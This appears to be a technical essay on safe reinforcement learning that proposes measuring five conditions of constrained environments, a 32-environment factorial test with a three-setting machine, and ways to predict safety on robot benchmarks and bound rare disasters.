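Researchers already vary ordinary kinds of difficulty one at a time. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides toy environments in which users can separately set the reward delay, the amount of noise and several other properties. Lessons from toy environments can carry over to more complex ones. Rajan and colleagues noticed that the length of a time step mattered in a toy environment, tuned it in more complex environments, and in some cases doubled performance.

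In *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) generate control tasks with a known best policy, so researchers can calculate the agent's regret exactly at every step. But an episode in these tasks fails when the agent's reward falls too low, so a study of safety would need a measure of safety separate from reward. Colosseum, the software that Conserva and Rauber wrote for their hardness tests, can check whether an agent can get from every state to every other. Every MDP in its benchmark passes this check, so none contains a trap.

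### Measuring the five conditions

Call a policy safe if its expected cost per episode is within the limit. The five measurements are then:

- **Recoverability:** of the states the agent can reach, the share from which some policy is certain to get back to the start.
- **Reward loss:** the reward of the best safe policy minus the reward of the best unsafe one.
- **Cost gap:** the smallest amount by which an unsafe policy exceeds the limit.
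- **Slack:** the limit minus the cost of the policy the agent already knows (the baseline).
- **Sharpness:** the steepest rise in cost, per unit of distance, between a safe action and an unsafe one.

The reward loss and cost gap should cover only deterministic policies. Otherwise the cost gap would always be zero, because a policy that mixes safe and unsafe actions can exceed the limit by an arbitrarily small amount.

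The definition of slack comes from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. The reward loss builds on *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which calls a policy "tempting" if it earns more than the best safe policy. Sun and colleagues call a limit with no tempting policies a "loose constraint". The reward loss turns this yes-or-no property into an amount, which is negative when an unsafe policy is tempting.

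In a small environment with known probabilities, researchers can compute all five exactly. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, describe a policy by the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities, so a linear program can find the best safe policy. If policies that randomise are excluded, a computer can check every remaining policy. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,049 policies that neither randomise nor depend on the step.

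The linear program also produces a multiplier for the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the multiplier is positive if the limit binds and zero if the best policy meets it with slack. In the original three-arm example, it is about 0.91 when the agent may randomise, so raising the limit by 0.01 adds about 0.009 to the reward. But the multiplier can't replace the reward loss, because it is zero whenever the limit doesn't bind, whether the best unsafe policy earns 0.5 less than the best safe one or only 0.001 less.

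### A machine with three settings

The three-arm example can serve as a test environment with a few additions. In each episode, the agent sets a machine's dial to A, B or C. The machine then runs normally, has a fault or is wrecked. A fault or a wreck has a cost of 1, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.10. Only C can wreck the machine, which it does in three episodes out of 1,000. Setting A is the known baseline and has a reward of 0.5. Setting B has a reward of 0.7 and an expected cost of 0.08. The four states are the start and the three outcomes.

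| Condition | Helpful value | Unhelpful value |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable states | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Reward loss from C | 0.5 (C earns 0.2) | −0.2 (C earns 0.9) |
| Cost gap of C | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Slack of A | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sharpness per unit of dial | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Using every combination of these values gives 2⁵ = 32 environments. Statisticians call this a factorial design.

Changing one condition must not change another, and two pairs of conditions need care to keep separate. A trap normally reduces the reward of unsafe policies too, because a wrecked machine earns nothing. To avoid this, a wreck has the same effect on the episode in which it happens in all 32 environments. The trap condition determines whether someone then replaces the machine. If nobody does, every later episode has a cost of 1 and a reward of 0.

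The other pair is cost gap and sharpness. If the spacing on the dial were fixed, raising C's cost would also make risk rise more sharply, so the distance between B and C has to change too. When C's cost is 0.22 higher than B's, that distance is 7.3 units for gradual risk and 0.73 units for sharp risk. A and B stay one unit apart.

### Three algorithms

The unmodified algorithm is UCB, which uses only reward. The doubly optimistic one is Chen and colleagues' rule, which drops a setting once its cost is clearly above the limit. The pessimistic one follows OptPess-LP, which starts from a known safe policy and comes from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. The pessimistic algorithm is given A's cost and can choose between settings at random.

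For this study, the pessimistic algorithm would also know the sharpness, L, which the published version doesn't use. Without L, gradual risk couldn't help any of the three algorithms, because each would learn about every setting separately. With L, the agent knows that a setting at distance d from A costs at most L·d more than A. It can therefore try that setting with a probability of up to

*slack / (L × d)*

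or in every episode if this is more than 1. For B, this works out as follows before the agent has tried it even once.

| | Gradual risk (L = 0.03) | Sharp risk (L = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Slack 0.05 | 100% | 17% |
| Slack 0.01 | 33% | 3% |

The published version of OptPess-LP would be unusable for this study because its very wide safety margins make its initial phase on the baseline far too long. With a slack of 0.05, its formulas imply more than ten million episodes on A. In a shorter run, it would behave identically in all 32 environments, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that slack and sharpness don't matter. All three algorithms should therefore use the same simple margin, √(2·ln t/n).

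In larger environments, Efroni and colleagues' OptCMDP could replace Chen and colleagues' rule. In each episode, it considers every constrained MDP that fits the data and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. Its guarantee covers a total that counts only the excesses over the cost limit. But OptCMDP can randomise, so it would keep mixing a tempting C with B even after C was proved unsafe. That would make the effect of the cost gap harder to see.

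### What to record

Each algorithm would run for 10,000 episodes in each environment with ten seeds, which makes 32 × 3 × 10 = 960 runs. These should take little compute. Rajan and colleagues trained a neural-network agent for 20,000 steps in about 35 seconds on one laptop core, and at that speed 960 runs would take a little over nine hours.

Each run needs three safety scores:

- **Violation at convergence** is the average excess over the limit in the last 1,000 episodes.
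- **Total violation** is the sum of all excesses during the run. Since the probabilities are known, researchers can use each episode's expected cost and avoid most of the noise.
- **The worst single event** is the largest total cost between the machine's breaking and its running again. An ordinary fault scores 1, but a wreck that nobody repairs could score nearly 10,000.

They should also record reward, because an agent that always plays A would have perfect safety scores.

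For each condition, the environments form 16 pairs that differ only in that condition. This gives each algorithm 160 runs with the condition and 160 without it. If the outcome is whether an agent wrecked its machine, the 95% margin of error on the difference in wreck rates is at most about 11 percentage points. Every run contributes to all five comparisons, and the researchers can also see whether one condition matters only when another is present.

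### What would count against each condition

| Condition | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable mistakes | Permanent wrecks make the worst event far larger for all three algorithms | Agents wreck the machine so rarely that permanence hardly matters |
| Unsafe behaviour earns less | UCB settles on B when C earns 0.2 and on C when it earns 0.9 | UCB is about equally safe in both cases |
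| Large cost gap | When C earns 0.9, the doubly optimistic algorithm has a lower total violation with a gap of 0.20 than with 0.05 | The total is as high or higher with the larger gap |
| Known policy with slack | The pessimistic algorithm stays within the limit and earns more with a slack of 0.05 | It earns as much with 0.01, or breaks the limit with 0.05 |
| Gradual risk | The pessimistic algorithm starts using B sooner when L is 0.03 | It is no faster, or breaks the limit despite knowing L |

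Permanent wrecks need a separate analysis because they hide the effects of the other conditions. When C earns 0.2, UCB typically plays it about 74 times in 10,000 episodes, which gives a 20% chance of a wreck. When C earns 0.9, a wreck is almost certain. Even the best policy within the limit would then play C in one episode out of 11 and wreck the machine in about 93% of runs. The comparisons for the other four conditions should therefore mainly use the environments where someone replaces the machine.

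UCB also provides a check on the code. It ignores cost, so given the same random numbers it should make exactly the same choices whatever the cost gap, slack or sharpness, at least until a permanent wreck. If it doesn't, the code probably has a mistake.

A study that tests only two values of each condition can miss a rise and fall between them. For example, total violation rises and then falls as the cost gap shrinks. With a tempting C, the doubly optimistic algorithm's total is typically about 92 for a gap of 0.20 and about 370 for 0.05. But for a gap of 0.01, the total can't exceed 100 even if the algorithm plays C in every episode. A study that compared only 0.20 with 0.01 could conclude that the gap makes no difference.

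Most of these predictions follow fairly directly from the theory for these algorithms, so the study would mainly test how large the effects are, how they combine, and whether the measurements work. A more demanding version would run PPO and its safe variants in the same 32 environments, since no theorem covers their behaviour there.

### Predicting results on real benchmarks

The other design would test whether the conditions explain existing results. It would follow Laidlaw and colleagues' work on the effective horizon, which compared properties of existing tasks with how well PPO and DQN learned them. Researchers would estimate the five quantities for each benchmark task, fit a formula on some tasks, and publish predictions for the rest before looking at their results.

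Robot simulators have too many states for exact answers, so each quantity needs an estimate:

- For reward loss, researchers could train several algorithms with and without the limit and compare the best rewards. They shouldn't use PPO's own results to predict whether PPO will be safe, because that would be circular.
- For the cost gap, they could save policies throughout training and measure how far the unsafe ones exceed the limit.
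- For slack, they could measure the cost of a simple baseline, such as standing still.
- For sharpness, they could restart the simulator from the same state many times with slightly different actions and record how much the cost changes.

These benchmarks can't test recoverability, however, because they reset after every episode, so it varies too little between tasks to predict differences in results. Researchers would have to modify the tasks so that some damage carried over from one episode to the next.

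Researchers should first check the estimates on closely related tasks whose order of difficulty is known. Nkhumise and colleagues tested measures of difficulty this way by comparing a one-joint robot arm with a two-joint arm of the same total length. They matched the lengths so that errors at the arm's tip would be of similar size and the tasks would differ mainly in the number of joints.

CRAX already includes some comparisons of this kind. Levels 1 to 3 of the speed task differ only in the speed limit, which falls from 1.41 to 0.71 metres per second for the humanoid robot. The task also has two cost formulas. The default assigns the same cost to any speed above the limit, while the graded version assigns a cost that grows with the excess speed. If researchers rescaled the graded cost to a similar average, switching between the formulas would change the sharpness and little else. The goal-reaching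 task is less suitable because its higher levels have smaller goals and a different number and mixture of hazards, so several conditions probably change together.

All three levels of a task should be held out together, because they are too similar to count as independent tests. Testing on another benchmark would be better, but Tomilin and colleagues based CRAX's navigation and speed tasks on Safety-Gymnasium, so only the other four families (the low ceiling, the walker's path, the spider and the robot arm) are new.

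### Scoring the predictions

PPO was safe in only 3 of the 50 cases on the two benchmarks, so a rule that always predicts "unsafe" would be 94% accurate. A common alternative to accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen safe task above a randomly chosen unsafe one. But *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) found on 17 benchmarks for AI agents that a method can have a good AUC and still estimate difficulty poorly. The AUC depends only on the order of the tasks, so it could be perfect even if a formula predicted a tenth of the true figure for every task.

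It would be better to predict the cost itself than whether it stays within the limit. That yes-or-no label is also unreliable for safe methods, because their costs often end up very close to the limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They prove that if some unsafe policy earns more reward than any safe one, and the agent can randomise between whole policies, the best safe policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit.

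Large prediction errors can be informative. Krsteski and Meyer used the difference between expected and observed difficulty to find faulty tasks, including some that were impossible and some whose solutions had leaked. In a safety benchmark, a task that is much safer than predicted may have hazards the agent never reaches.

Overfitting is a serious risk. When Conserva and colleagues replaced their single formula for DQN's regret with one for each type of environment, using 20 coefficients in total, the share of variation explained rose from 9% to 65%. These figures measure how well the formulas fit the existing data, so predictions for new tasks would probably be worse. CRAX has only eight families of tasks, so a formula with five conditions could fit them well by chance.

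### Conditions that occur together

In real tasks, the conditions often occur together. A walking robot that falls loses future reward, and it usually starts to lean before it falls. If walking tasks turn out to be safe, the reward loss and the gradual risk explain the result equally well. Running more seeds wouldn't help, because both conditions are present in every run. Researchers would need tasks with only one of them, such as a walking robot that keeps receiving reward after a fall.

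Tomilin and colleagues left out very easy and very hard tasks, and this kind of selection can also create misleading patterns. Suppose that two helpful conditions are unrelated and each occurs in half of all tasks. If designers discard tasks with both conditions as too easy and tasks with neither as too hard, every remaining task has exactly one, so the conditions look like perfect opposites. The benchmark then can't show what happens when both are present or both are absent. A fair test would also need the discarded tasks.

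Too few seeds would add noise to both the estimates and the results. CRAX's seed study suggests using at least five seeds to measure average scores, and measuring rare failures requires many more.

### Disasters that never appear in the data

Suppose that each training run independently has a probability p of a disaster. The chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%. For 300 runs,

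*(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099*

If a large number of runs, n, produces no disasters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is roughly 3/n. Zero disasters in 300 runs is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 1%, so there could be about ten disasters if 1,000 robots learned in the same way.

| Runs without a disaster | Highest rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
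| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 960 | 0.31% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ten seeds per environment therefore provide very little evidence about rare disasters. If none of the 960 runs had a disaster, the upper bound on the average disaster rate would be 0.31%, but the rate could be much higher in one environment or for one algorithm. This bound also requires the runs to be independent. If researchers train one policy and see no disasters in 300 test episodes, they can bound that policy's disaster rate at about 1% per episode, but another seed could produce a much more dangerous policy.

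In the three-setting environments, researchers know that each play of C has a 0.3% chance of wrecking the machine, so they can calculate an agent's risk without waiting for a wreck. An agent that played C 100 times had a 26% chance of wrecking the machine, even if it never did. Robot benchmarks don't provide such probabilities. Researchers could start many test episodes close to a hazard and count how many end badly, but they would also have to estimate how often the agent gets that close during ordinary training.
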